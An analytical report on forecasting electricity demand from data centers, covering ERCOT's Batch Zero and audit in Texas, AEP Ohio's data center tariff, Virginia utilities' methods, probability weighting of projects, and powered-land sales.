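Texas changed its rules again in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires large electricity customers to contribute to the cost of connecting to the grid. The law also requires the commission to set the conditions a large customer must meet before ERCOT includes it in a forecast, as *PUC, RRC Implement in 2025 New Utility Laws* explains. If a data center moves in beside an existing power plant, the law protects ERCOT's access to that plant in an emergency. Vegas told senators that a new plant built together with a data center would not face the same limits, which gives developers a reason to build new plants with their data centers.

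In February 2026 ERCOT asked utilities for information on every medium load (25 to 74.9 megawatts) and large load they expected. The preliminary forecast based on their answers was 278,003 megawatts for 2029 and 367,790 for 2032. A year earlier, the discounted forecast for 2029 had been 127,905 megawatts.

Nearly all of the surprising growth in ERCOT's forecast came from the utilities' lists. Without them, the forecast reached only about 111 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT says Texas demand could quadruple but cautions forecast may be inflated*. The lists added roughly 257 gigawatts, 228 of them for data centers. State law required utilities to report even projects that a developer had only discussed with them, so some of the listed projects may not have gone much further than that.

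On the day it published the forecast, ERCOT said in a news release that it was "not a prediction of what will be built," and Vegas said it was higher than the growth ERCOT expected. Texas Scorecard reported that ERCOT also wrote to the commission about its "concerns with using the preliminary load forecast values" to plan power lines or judge whether Texas would have enough power plants. The new rules required ERCOT to file the forecast anyway, but allowed it to propose a correction if it had evidence, such as the share of past projects that had materialized.

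### Two corrections

On May 18, 2026, ERCOT offered the commission two ways to lower the forecast, both described in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

One was a historical realization rate. In 2025, ERCOT had requested information about large loads that planned to connect. From the responses, it selected the computing projects (data centers and cryptocurrency mines) that expected to energize by March 1, 2026, and checked how many had done so. This is a much better measure than dividing operating load by the whole queue, because every project in the sample was already due to be energized. ERCOT's notice to market participants describes the sample but does not give the resulting rate.

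The sample is an imperfect guide to 2032. Projects due within about a year of the survey were probably further along than a typical request, so their success rate could be too high for the rest of the queue. It could also be too low, because a project that opened in April 2026, only a month late, would count as a failure. The rate also doesn't measure how much power a site uses once it is energized.

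The alternative was to use the loads that qualified for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of large-load requests. ERCOT recommended this option because the study would lead to a plan for new power lines and because the industry had examined the study's rules more closely. The commission agreed on June 18. ERCOT wrote in its monthly bulletin that the new forecast would use only the most advanced category of projects in Batch Zero.

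That choice suits a grid planner better than a forecaster. Batch Zero measures how far a project has advanced through studies and paperwork, whereas the realization rate measures whether similar projects were connected on schedule. Progress through a queue is useful evidence, but power plant developers often withdraw even after signing connection agreements. A forecaster would want to start with the advanced projects and then discount them based on the realization rate.

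### How Batch Zero sorts projects

Batch Zero replaces one-by-one reviews with a single study of many projects. ERCOT places each request in one of three groups:

- Base load consists of mature projects with completed studies. They receive all the power they asked for without another study.
- Studied load consists of projects that are less certain to fit on the grid. ERCOT works out how much power each can reliably have in each year from 2028 to 2032.
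- Excluded load has not advanced far enough and must wait for a later batch.

To be eligible, a project generally needed a qualifying study by July 10, 2026. By the same date, its developer had to supply a dynamic model, a computer model of how the site's equipment would respond to a disturbance on the grid. ERCOT allowed no extensions. Projects already running did not need the model.

Developers also had to attest that their projects met the rules, and ERCOT planned to check a sample of them. It could ask for purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, property agreements, land use approvals, construction contracts, and agreements with the companies that would use the site. It could disqualify a project that failed to produce these documents. Outside forecasters look for much of the same evidence in public records.

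If ERCOT moved a project from base load to studied load, the developer had to bring its financial security up to $50,000 per megawatt. For a gigawatt campus, that is $50 million, or less than 0.1% of the cost of building and equipping it. That might deter a speculator with no tenant, but it would hardly deter a large technology company that wants to keep a second site in reserve.

Vegas showed senators the preliminary results on July 29. The average sizes below follow from his figures.

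| Preliminary result | Projects | Gigawatts | Average size in megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 |
| Eligible, group undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 |
| Not eligible: no dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 430 |
| Not eligible: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 |

About 205 gigawatts were eligible, about twice the little over 100 gigawatts that ERCOT had expected in its June bulletin to qualify as base or studied load. The requests in the table add up to 498 gigawatts, which suggests that the queue had grown again since June.

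Projects eligible as base load were about half the size of those without a qualifying study. If this pattern holds, developers will complete a larger share of projects than of megawatts, so a forecaster who applies the project completion rate to the megawatts requested will overestimate capacity.

ERCOT still had to review the application materials and decide which eligible projects would enter the study, and even an included project might receive less power than it had requested. In June the energy research firm Enverus had estimated that Batch Zero would total only 21.7 gigawatts. For that estimate to be right, ERCOT would have to turn away almost nine tenths of the eligible capacity, including two thirds of what it had provisionally called base load.

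Adding the 65 gigawatts of base load to the 111 gigawatts that ERCOT expected without the utilities' lists gives a rough corrected forecast of 176 gigawatts in 2032, less than half the April number. This sum double-counts any base load that is already running, but it is close to what ERCOT told senators, which *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) summarized as a doubling of demand by 2032. In September, however, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) cited a lower ERCOT forecast of 154 gigawatts by 2035.

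### Speculation or a sign of where developers want to build

Many people in the industry think most requests in the queue do not reflect real demand, and the small amount of operating load fits this view. Energy Central describes "phantom" requests from large technology companies that apply at several sites and intend to use only some of them. Applying too early hurts a developer much less than losing a place in line, and the Batch Zero deadline probably encouraged companies to apply before they were ready. ERCOT seems to recognize the problem, since it has proposed annual batches partly to reduce the pressure on developers to get into any particular one.

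There is also good evidence that many of the requests are serious. By July 2026 developers had obtained studies and supplied models for 326 projects, which takes more effort than calling a utility. Utilities are also planning for these projects. *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026) reports that CenterPoint, which serves Houston, expected about 14 gigawatts to be eligible for Batch Zero and its own load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029. Even if developers file ten requests for every data center they finish, as some analysts believe, the June queue would still represent about 47 gigawatts of real projects, more than ten times the load operating in July.

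Duplicate requests can spoil a forecast for Texas when some of the copies are in other states. A developer who applies at three Texas sites and builds at one has still built in Texas, but one who also applied in Ohio and Virginia may build there instead. Statewide totals don't show which requests have copies elsewhere.

Comparing Texas with other regions is harder still, because Texas utilities had to report even tentative projects. Kay and colleagues' list of planned sites is a more believable measure of the state's appeal. It also suggests that Texas is attractive to developers, since the state's share of national computing nearly doubles on that list.

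Within Texas, approved projects are more informative than the full queue. An ERCOT study of how large loads respond to faults shows roughly where approved capacity has clustered. It found four groups whose sites could together drop more than 3.2 gigawatts of demand at once, concentrated in West and Far West Texas and in North and North Central Texas. None was yet drawing enough power to create this risk, but they could if every approved site increased to full power.

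### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections to the ERCOT grid while officials audited the queue. Projects had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities, and those that refused could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

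The order quickly affected Batch Zero. In July, Vegas had told senators that ERCOT would decide by August 7 which projects to include and announce the results by September 2. When he presented the same preliminary figures to a Texas House committee on August 19, the decision was due "later this year." Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that the corrected forecast depended on those classifications and that officials warned the pause could affect it too.

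A pause like this damages a forecast more than ordinary delays do. A late transformer holds up one campus, and across a hundred campuses some will be early and others late. The governor's order could delay all of them at once, including projects with land, equipment and a tenant. A forecast that treats each site's delay as independent will therefore be too confident about how much capacity Texas will have by a given date.

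But the audit may also provide the information that the queue lacks. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). If the answers show who owns each project, ERCOT could see when one company is behind several requests in Texas. To find copies filed in other states, it would also need those states' records. ERCOT had not released the audit by December 7, when The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that it would appear that week.

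## Ohio and Virginia: counting only customers who have committed money

Texas tried to sort its requests for power after they had exceeded five times the state's record demand. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and other parts of Ohio, stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023. During the pause, according to the law firm Vorys, it studied the effects of about 30 gigawatts of expected data center load. When it began accepting data centers again in July 2025, it required developers to commit money at each step toward a connection.

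The new terms come from one of two competing settlements. AEP Ohio, the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio and the official consumer advocate backed the one the commission adopted (PUCO, 2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association backed the other. The manufacturers have since become the main critics of AEP Ohio's forecasts, so they are both a source on this dispute and a party to it.

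### What a data center has to commit

A tariff is the set of prices and conditions under which a utility serves a class of customers. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers and expansions of at least 25 megawatts. The table shows what it would require of a 500-megawatt campus that takes four years to reach full size.

| Step | What the developer commits |
|---|---|
| Load study | Control of a specific site, through ownership, a lease or an option, and a fee of $100,000 |
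| Letter of authorization | Repayment of all the utility's construction costs if the developer cancels or delays by more than 12 months |
| Electric service agreement | Payment for at least 425 megawatts a month at full size, under a 12-year contract |
| Collateral | Half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless the company has strong credit and plenty of cash |
| Early exit | Three more years of minimum charges, and no exit before the end of year nine |

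The campus pays for those 425 megawatts, or 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses far less. The minimum is lower while the campus is growing, because the contract can start at 50% of full capacity in the first year and rise to 90% in the fourth. Data centers that already had service or a contract kept their old terms, at least for now.

### From 30 gigawatts to 5.6

After the tariff, requests fell to 13 gigawatts, according to news reports and slides that the utility's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), presented to PJM. News reports often put the original queue at 30 gigawatts, but AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) puts it at 38, so the drop was somewhere between 57% and 66%.

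AEP Ohio told the regulator in February 2026 that developers had signed contracts for only 5,642 megawatts, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | About 30 | 100% |
| Study requested and fee paid, September 2025 | 13.0 | 43% |
| Contract signed, February 2026 | 5.6 | 19% |

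The first drop is the more surprising one because the study cost so little. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* reports that the 13 gigawatts came from 36 sites. At up to $100,000 per site, the fees totaled at most $3.6 million, or less than $300 per megawatt. The fee wasn't the only reason 17 gigawatts dropped out, since developers also needed control of a site and knew that stricter terms would follow. But a developer with a serious plan would hardly have given up its place over so small a fee.

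The moratorium probably made the drop look bigger. For 28 months developers could join the queue but could not sign contracts, so the queue filled with projects they had since moved or abandoned. A utility that had kept processing requests might see a smaller drop from the same tariff.

The requests indicated the location of demand more reliably than the amount. Central Ohio had 75% of the megawatts that entered studies and 86% of those that developers signed for. Metered demand is consistent with this. The energy researcher Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, compared four Ohio utilities and found significant recent growth only at AEP Ohio.

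The utility had also signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, which brought the total to 17,861. Its customers' combined demand has peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts in recent years. More than two thirds of the contracted load comes from developers who never had to accept the new terms, so the tariff's success in removing weak projects is little evidence of how sound their projects are.

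### The manufacturers' charge

AEP's forecast had never included the whole queue. AEP (2024) counted signed agreements for the years to 2030 and, for later years, added 60% of the requests from developers who controlled land in areas short of grid capacity. It took the 60% from the minimum share of contracted capacity that customers then had to pay for. When the tariff raised the minimum to 85%, AEP raised its forecasting percentage to match:

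13.0 gigawatts of study requests × 85% = 11.1 gigawatts

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher* (2026) objects that the old percentage would have given 7.8 gigawatts, and that the new tariff therefore added 3.3 gigawatts to the forecast without adding any data centers. The association also points out that AEP did not account for developers who would pay for a study and then decline to sign.

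Both objections are sound. A minimum payment determines what a customer owes, which can be very different from what it uses. It might improve forecasts indirectly, since a developer who must pay for 85% of its capacity has a reason to request less, but that would not make 85% the right estimate of use. Many developers also declined to sign. Five months after AEP presented the 11.1 gigawatts, it had contracts for 5.6, or 4.8 after the same 85% adjustment. The study requests made up half of the 22.3 gigawatts that AEP eventually expected to add in Ohio. Replacing them with the signed contracts would reduce the total to about 16.

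AEP counted customers without contracts because, where the grid is full, a developer can't sign until the utility plans a new line, and planners won't approve the line until the demand appears in a forecast. AEP called this a "circular reference" and argued that including some unsigned load would resolve it. A forecast limited to contracts can therefore be too low in the places where developers most want to build.

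When the manufacturers published their report, an AEP Ohio spokesperson told Utility Dive that the company was changing its forecasts to include only load under signed agreements. The spokesperson also said that collateral protected other customers if a data center used less power than it had promised. The February letter to the regulator said the lower figure would go into PJM's transmission planning. The association's president replied that AEP had still not reduced the figure it was giving PJM, and asked for proof.

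Soon afterward, in a separate case about a transmission charge, the regulator's staff found that AEP Ohio had "significantly overstated" its billing forecasts and had counted some data centers more than once, including in categories meant for small businesses, according to Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts*. AEP Ohio accepted the lower numbers. By July it had cut some of the disputed forecasts by as much as 33%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026). These forecasts are used to divide costs among customers, and PJM uses different ones to plan the grid, but the double counting is a reason to check both.

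AEP may also have little financial reason to forecast cautiously. According to a statement from the manufacturers carried by Graphic Media Alliance, AEP's chief financial officer told investors in 2025 that, given the protections in its contracts, "it doesn't really matter to us financially" whether the load arrives. Minimum payments protect the utility if its forecast is too high, but they don't make the forecast more accurate.

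### From utility forecasts to PJM's

PJM forecasts ordinary demand itself and then adds the large loads that utilities report. Under its manual, a utility should have a contract with the customer and should account for any power plant at the site. The manufacturers argue that a looser rule for "industry-level" growth lets utilities avoid these checks, and that PJM usually changes the utilities' numbers very little. Utility Dive reported that PJM had tightened its reviews in 2025.

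Utilities in the region count projects differently. Exelon, whose utilities also belong to PJM, began its 2025 forecast with 20 gigawatts of projects that had made financial and construction commitments, cut that to 14 because data centers tend to use less than they reserve, and left out another 45 gigawatts of requests. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, describes Exelon's method and more than a dozen others. AEP, by contrast, was counting 85% of projects that had only paid for a study, which made Ohio's share of PJM's growth look too large.

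PJM's forecasting record before the AI boom was poor. The manufacturers reproduce a graph from the Bipartisan Policy Center and Koomey Analytics in which actual electricity use falls far below a long series of PJM forecasts made before 2022. The graph covers the whole region during a period when national demand barely grew. It can't show how well PJM predicted demand in Dominion Energy's part of Virginia, because flat or falling use elsewhere could hide rapid growth there.

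### Contracts and meters in Virginia

Dominion Energy Virginia has more experience with data centers than almost any other utility. Its customers pass through three contract stages, which Charles River Associates' *Utility Planning Best Practices* (2025) lists:

- A substation engineering letter of authorization lets Dominion start designing the equipment that will serve the site.
- A construction letter of authorization lets it start building.
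- An electric service agreement sets the terms on which the customer will receive and pay for power.

Wilson and Meyer explain that a letter of authorization almost always involves money, sometimes as a nonrefundable deposit. The service agreement then fixes the length of the contract, the minimum bill and how fast demand will rise. Each stage is better evidence than the last, so adding all three into one "contracted" total gives an engineering letter the same weight as a 12-year commitment to buy power.

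The best test of these stages would follow each year's engineering letters to see how many megawatts reached a service agreement, how many Dominion connected, and how much power those sites then used. Some utilities do such checks privately. Wilson and Meyer looked for a published validation of any large-load forecast and found none, even from utilities that publish validations of their forecasts for ordinary demand. They expect the first large-load validations to become possible in 2026 or 2027, since most utilities only began making these forecasts in 2023 or 2024.

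Dominion's forecast is indirect evidence of how much it trusts its contracts. The utility once weighted contracts by how likely they were to produce demand, but it found the results too conservative. It now relies on more than 11 years of customer usage data, with a separate statistical model for each of its seven largest data center customers and an eighth for everyone else.

These models predict that demand through the mid-2030s will be well below what customers have contracted for. Dominion evidently expects customers to increase their use slowly or never reach the contracted amount. It has found that cloud companies take three to five years to reach full demand, and that data centers with many tenants take five to seven.

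The models also allow for growth from customers who haven't signed anything yet, which a list of contracts can't do. But they are trained on Dominion's records, which include few data centers resembling a gigawatt AI campus. They also forecast by company, so a model might correctly predict a customer's growth without identifying the site.

The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC), a smaller utility in the same cluster, pays more attention to the site. It treats every data center as a large load, whatever its size. A project needs a contract to enter the forecast, and NOVEC then asks four further questions about it:

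- Does the developer control the site?
- How firm is the site plan?
- Is there a workable way to bring in power?
- Is there a workable path to zoning approval?

NOVEC uses the answers to put the project in a category, which determines how much of the project's load it counts. NOVEC also runs simulations for some parts of the forecast and uses past projects to estimate how much power a new one will draw.

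This method is well suited to forecasting where capacity will be built because every project in the list has an address. The zoning question is particularly useful, since a developer can pay for a substation and still lose a county board vote. An outsider can also answer some of NOVEC's questions from public records. However, the method can't forecast further ahead than developers have made plans for particular sites.

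### Weighting each project

These methods differ mainly in how they fill in three numbers for each project. The general formula is:

Expected load in year t = sum over all projects of (p × M × u)

Here p is the probability that a project at its current stage will be built, M is the megawatts requested, and u is peak utilization in year t, the site's highest power draw that year as a share of M. Peak utilization is zero until the site is energized, then rises as the data center fills with equipment.

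*Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), from the consulting firm E3, uses similar inputs, with separate assumptions for the share of projects that fail, how long projects take to open, and how quickly and how far their demand rises. Wilson and Meyer also recommend keeping these factors separate. A utility that expects 500 megawatts from 1,500 requested might think that most projects will fail, or that most will open but use far less power than they requested, and the number of data centers built would be very different in each case.

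California's energy agency publishes its weights, which makes them useful for an example.

| Stage of project | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed service agreement | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | Not counted | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry only | Not counted | Not counted | 10% |

The agency also multiplies each project's capacity by 67%, because data centers served by the utility PG&E peak at about two thirds of the capacity they requested. If a developer gives no schedule, the agency assumes demand rises evenly over seven years.

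Suppose a utility has three projects. Project A has a signed agreement for 300 megawatts and opens at the start of 2027. Projects B and C have each applied for 600 megawatts and plan to open at the start of 2029. The table uses the middle weights.

| Project | p | M | u at end of 2030 | Expected load, 2030 | u at end of 2035 | Expected load, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 300 | 38% | 80 | 67% | 141 |
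| B | 33% | 600 | 19% | 38 | 67% | 133 |
| C | 33% | 600 | 19% | 38 | 67% | 133 |
| Total | | 1,500 | | 156 | | 406 |

The utility should expect about 10% of the requested megawatts by the end of 2030 and 27% by the end of 2035. The count depends heavily on the method. If all three had paid for studies, AEP's 2025 rule would eventually count 1,275 megawatts, while a rule that counted only signed contracts, reduced to 70% as Exelon does, would count 210.

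ERCOT has measured both factors. It found that 55.4% of large projects due in 2024 were running by February 2025, and it used that figure to reduce officer-letter loads. Data centers that opened between 2022 and 2024 were drawing 49.8% of the power they had requested. Multiplying the two gives 28%, close to the result for 2035. The agreement is partly luck, because ERCOT measured younger sites that may still have been growing.

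Utilization can also be low because the utility planned for less power than the customer requested. The developer STACK Infrastructure complained that Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, had used such weights to plan less power for a finished building than the company had requested, which kept it from fully leasing the building. If a utility discounts a request and builds its grid to match, the customer's low demand will make the discount look accurate.

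### When two applications come from one customer

Suppose that B and C belong to the same company, which intends to build only one of them. If 33% is the chance that the company builds at all, each site's chance is 16.5%. Together they contribute 133 megawatts in 2035 instead of 265, and the total falls from 406 to 273.

That correction is right only if the 33% didn't already allow for duplicates. A utility that calculates its success rate from old applications has already counted every withdrawn duplicate as a failure. If it then halves B and C, it discounts them twice. In that case the expected total should stay at 406, but the range of outcomes changes, because two copies of one project can't both open, whereas two unrelated projects would have an 11% chance of both opening.

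If C were in another utility's territory, the two utilities might not know about the copy. Each would add 133 megawatts to its forecast, and a regional planner who added the forecasts together would count 133 megawatts too many.

Some planners try to identify duplicate proposals. The grid operator for much of the Midwest checks whether a customer has filed the same building plans in several places and, if so, lowers its estimate of each project's odds. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, asks customers directly about other sites. Georgia Power estimates the probability that a customer will choose Georgia for a project and, separately, the probability that the customer will choose Georgia Power as its supplier. It then runs thousands of simulations in which each project either opens or fails. If a customer has a 50% chance of choosing Georgia and an 80% chance of then choosing Georgia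 Power, the project's probability is 40% before any allowance for delay or cancellation. This approach includes the choice of location in the forecast, but planners still have to guess the probabilities.

### What a large company can afford to hold

Ohio's experience is good evidence that requiring customers to commit money removes weak requests. The remaining projects may not all be real, though, because the companies with the most money can afford to reserve more than they need.

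Suppose the minimum charge in Ohio were $10 a month for each kilowatt. A 500-megawatt campus would then owe at least about $550 million over a 12-year contract, which is only about 2% of the cost of building and equipping it at the prices Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025. By the earlier estimate of the cost of delay, the campus would lose about as much revenue by opening three or four months late. A company that feared a longer delay at its preferred site could reasonably sign a contract for a second site.

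The collateral rule is weakest for the same companies. A developer must deposit or guarantee half of its minimum charges unless it has high credit ratings and more than ten times the required collateral in cash. This exemption makes sense for a utility worried about unpaid bills. It is a problem for a forecaster, though, because the firms most able to hold spare sites may have to put up the least money in advance. The tariff also lets a customer shrink its commitment later by passing up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, if the utility agrees.

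The tariff may also filter out real projects. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff penalizes some of the state's most promising customers. A small developer with a good site might fail to raise the collateral, then sell the land to a larger one or build in another state. Developers who paid for studies but didn't sign contracts account for 7.4 gigawatts, and some of that may still be built. The manufacturers count more than 1.8 gigawatts of gas plants planned to supply Ohio data centers directly, so a list of utility contracts can miss some of the state's computing capacity.

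Wilson and Meyer are cautious about such tariffs for similar reasons. They write that stricter terms should reduce speculation but can't remove the uncertainty created by very rich customers with several large sites, and that it will take a decade or more to be sure the policies have worked. Utility forecasters also told the project team that they had little confidence in data center companies' predictions of their own demand, even after the companies had signed a contract.

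Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads across all its utilities rose by 22% to 84 gigawatts in October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. SB Energy is developing a campus of about that size at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon. AEP (2026) says the developer has committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission and that power should begin flowing in 2029.

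That is about $400,000 per megawatt, eight times the security that Texas asks of some projects in its Batch Zero study, but less than 1% of what 10.4 gigawatts of finished AI data centers would cost. California's middle weights would count the project as 4.9 gigawatts of expected load, which is an average across the possibilities that all, part or none of the campus is built. A forecast for Ohio would be more useful if it gave two totals, one with the campus and one without it.

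## Sales of land with power

A developer who has a site, zoning approval and a utility agreement can sell all three to another company instead of building. These sales are useful evidence for a forecaster because the buyer has committed a large sum to one address and the deed is usually public. But the deed can come years after the developer chose the site, and the land may change hands again before anyone builds on it.

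### What the buyer gets

Powered land costs more than farmland mainly because of its electricity supply, so a buyer needs to know how much power the seller can guarantee. McCabe and Shand advise in *The rise of data centre powered land strategies* that buyers check the grid connection agreement, which should state the maximum number of megawatts and the work needed to deliver them. A seller who has only an application or a completed study can offer a place in a queue but no right to electricity.

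Even a signed connection agreement may not guarantee power on time. Grid companies seldom accept liability for connecting a site late, and the connection may depend on new lines or substations that the landowner doesn't control. CBRE Investment Management's *Powered Land* (2026) notes that investors often require a binding contract in which the utility guarantees its timetable. Buyers can also hold back part of the price until the power arrives, or negotiate a clawback, which lets them recover money if it doesn't. The sale of one campus in Chicago would close only if the site secured key permits and a 600-megavolt-ampere connection, enough for up to about 600 megawatts. An announced price can therefore include money that the seller never receives.

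The contracted megawatts also have to cover cooling. McCabe and Shand suggest assuming a PUE of 1.5, which would leave 400 of 600 megawatts for computing. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, which would leave 500.

Otherwise the deal resembles an ordinary land purchase. The buyer may get ownership, a lease or an option, and needs suitable zoning and the right to run cables across neighboring land. A large AI site also needs high-capacity fiber along more than one route, though McCabe and Shand consider fiber a smaller risk than power. Some cooling systems use a lot of water, and GlobeSt's *Some Farmers Are Rejecting Massive Data Center Buyouts* (2026) cites access to water as one reason developers want farmland.

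### Why the deed comes late

Some property companies now specialize in preparing sites. Hines maps the grid, negotiates with landowners and gives utilities financial guarantees, according to CRE Daily's *Powered Land Demand Reshapes Real Estate In The AI Era*. Walter-Warner reports in *Developers muscle into game as “powered land” becomes next frontier* that Hines's investment chief thinks land becomes a tradable commodity once a utility has committed to supply it with power.

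Mauro (2026), in *Where value is created in data center land*, estimates that developers typically spend 30 to 40 months on power, zoning and finding a tenant before a sale appears in a commercial database. Mauro works for Altus Group, which values property, and describes the process from conversations with active buyers. If the estimate is right, a forecaster who reads utility filings and zoning agendas could find many sites years before the sale.

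Private options hide the early stages of a sale, and subsidiaries can then hide who is involved. In 2025, 97 acres in Leesburg, Virginia, sold for $615 million. The buyer and seller acted through affiliates, so a search of the deeds for well-known company names could have missed the sale.

Official valuations can be misleading too. At the Digital Gateway, a proposed data center district in Prince William County, Virginia, the developers QTS and Compass agreed to pay landowners $1 million an acre, according to Bristow Beat's *Pageland Lane Residents' Property Taxes Plummet Following Rezoning*. Bristow Beat's *Prince William County Discounts Real Estate Assessment of Digital Gateway Properties* explains that the county usually assessed data center land at $1.5 million an acre, but applied three discounts there that lowered the figure to $438,750, less than half the agreed price.

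Refused offers show where developers want to build, but they leave no deed, so a forecaster learns of them only if a landowner discloses them. Farmers have turned down as much as $120,000 an acre, GlobeSt reports. In Ashburn, the center of Virginia's data center cluster, a developer offered the owners of about 150 homes $4.4 million an acre, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*.

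### A third of the money, from 16 sales

The broker Avison Young counted nearly 540 sales of American development sites in the first quarter of 2026. Data center sites made up 3% of the sales and 30% of the money spent, according to its *Quantity versus quality*. Buyers spent $3.3 billion on 16 data center parcels, compared with 20 parcels bought a year earlier, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*. Spending rose 141% over the year, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Land Deals Surge 141%, Reshaping U.S. Development Market* (2026), which implies that the average price per sale tripled, from about $68 million to $206 million.

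One site in San Antonio sold for more than $1 billion, about a third of the quarter's total. Dollars are also a poor measure of future capacity because land prices vary so much. $3.3 billion would buy about 520 acres at the Leesburg price, but nearly 118,000 acres at $28,000 an acre, Mauro's median for sites of more than 1,000 acres.

Avison Young also has a financial interest in this market. It was managing more than $200 million of data center land sales for 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Data Center Deals Are Gaining Ground in the 1031 Exchange Landscape* (2026). Sheldon, in *CRE Services a Quiet Champion of the Data Center Boom*, expects data center growth to give property service firms more chances to earn money. Public deeds limit how far a broker can misstate a completed sale. But brokers decide which sales to count as data center land, and reports of record prices may attract new sellers.

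### Prices and capacity in northern Virginia

Individual sales give a rough record of data center land prices in Loudoun and Prince William counties, the two largest parts of the cluster. No public index tracks these prices.

| County | Date | What sold | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun | 2019 | 25 acres in Ashburn, with buildings, for $26.1 million | $1.0 million |
| Loudoun | November 2025 | 97 acres in Leesburg for $615 million | $6.3 million |
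| Loudoun | January 2026 | 84 acres of farmland for $100 million | $1.2 million |
| Prince William | 2021–2022 | 270 acres in Bristow, before rezoning, for $51.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Prince William | October 2025 | 38 acres in Gainesville for $160 million | $4.2 million |
| Prince William | November 2025 | 188 acres of the Bristow site for $700 million | $3.7 million |

Prices clearly rose, but the two recent Loudoun sales differ by a factor of five, so an average depends heavily on which sites sell. GlobeSt's *Data Centers Muscle In on Developers' Turf* (2026) reports an estimate by one of the brokers on the January sale that even the cheaper site sold for ten times its value as farmland. The price per acre also depends on which acres are counted. In an older Loudoun sale, only about 140 of 280 acres were buildable, so the price was $589,000 per usable acre but half that for the whole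 site, according to figures in Mission Critical's *JLL Completes 280-Acre Land Sale At Washington Dulles Gateway*.

Data center capacity rose over the same years. Prince William County's *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report 2024* (2025) shows that the capacity of fully equipped data centers there grew from 622 megawatts at the start of 2023 to 862 a year later, while capacity under construction grew from 372 to 660. GlobeSt's *US Data Center Capacity Reaches Record Levels but More Still Needed* (2025) reports that the broker CBRE counted 3,480 megawatts across northern Virginia in mid-2025. CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) gives 4,040 for the end of 2025, and CBRE counted 4,497 by mid-2026.

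These trends don't show that land prices predicted capacity, because data centers that opened in 2025 generally stand on land that developers secured years earlier, when prices were much lower. The record sales of late 2025 can only be tested as predictors against capacity that opens later in the decade.

Land is far cheaper in newer markets. In Mauro's study of 80 sales, the median price was $2.8 million an acre in northern Virginia and between $100,000 and $460,000 in Phoenix, Atlanta and central Ohio. Yet Phoenix had 1.9 gigawatts running at the end of 2025 and another 1.2 under construction, according to Knight Frank's *Data Centre Atlas* (2026). Green Street's *Data Centers* (2026) lists comparatively cheap land and faster access to power among Dallas's advantages.

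Mauro concludes that land prices in a region depend most on how much power utilities have committed to data centers. Within a region, land less than half a mile from a substation sold for about twice as much as comparable land two to five miles away. Sites under 25 acres sold for a median of $3.3 million an acre. These effects are hard to separate with only 80 sales. The cheapest regions and the largest sites have the same median, $28,000 an acre, so a few sales of huge rural sites may account for both.

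If Mauro is right about committed power, land prices follow utility contracts, so a forecaster who already has the utility's totals may learn little from the prices.

### What a megawatt of land costs

An Ashburn sale provides enough detail to convert acres into megawatts. JK Land Holdings, a company that buys and resells sites, paid $60 million for the 25.3 acres in the table's first row, with plans for a 360,000-square-foot data center, according to CommercialSearch's *JK Land Holdings Plans Northern Virginia Data Center*. Prince William County assumes 175 watts per square foot when it has no direct figure for a building:

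360,000 square feet × 175 watts = 63 megawatts

$60 million ÷ 63 megawatts = about $950,000 per megawatt

A finished data center costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt without its chips, according to a Cushman & Wakefield guide summarized in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. CBRE gives $14 million to $16 million for buildings designed for dense AI equipment. The Ashburn land would be about 6% of the cost of such a building, close to Cushman & Wakefield's average of 7%. If chips are included at the prices Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025, the land would be less than 2% of the total.

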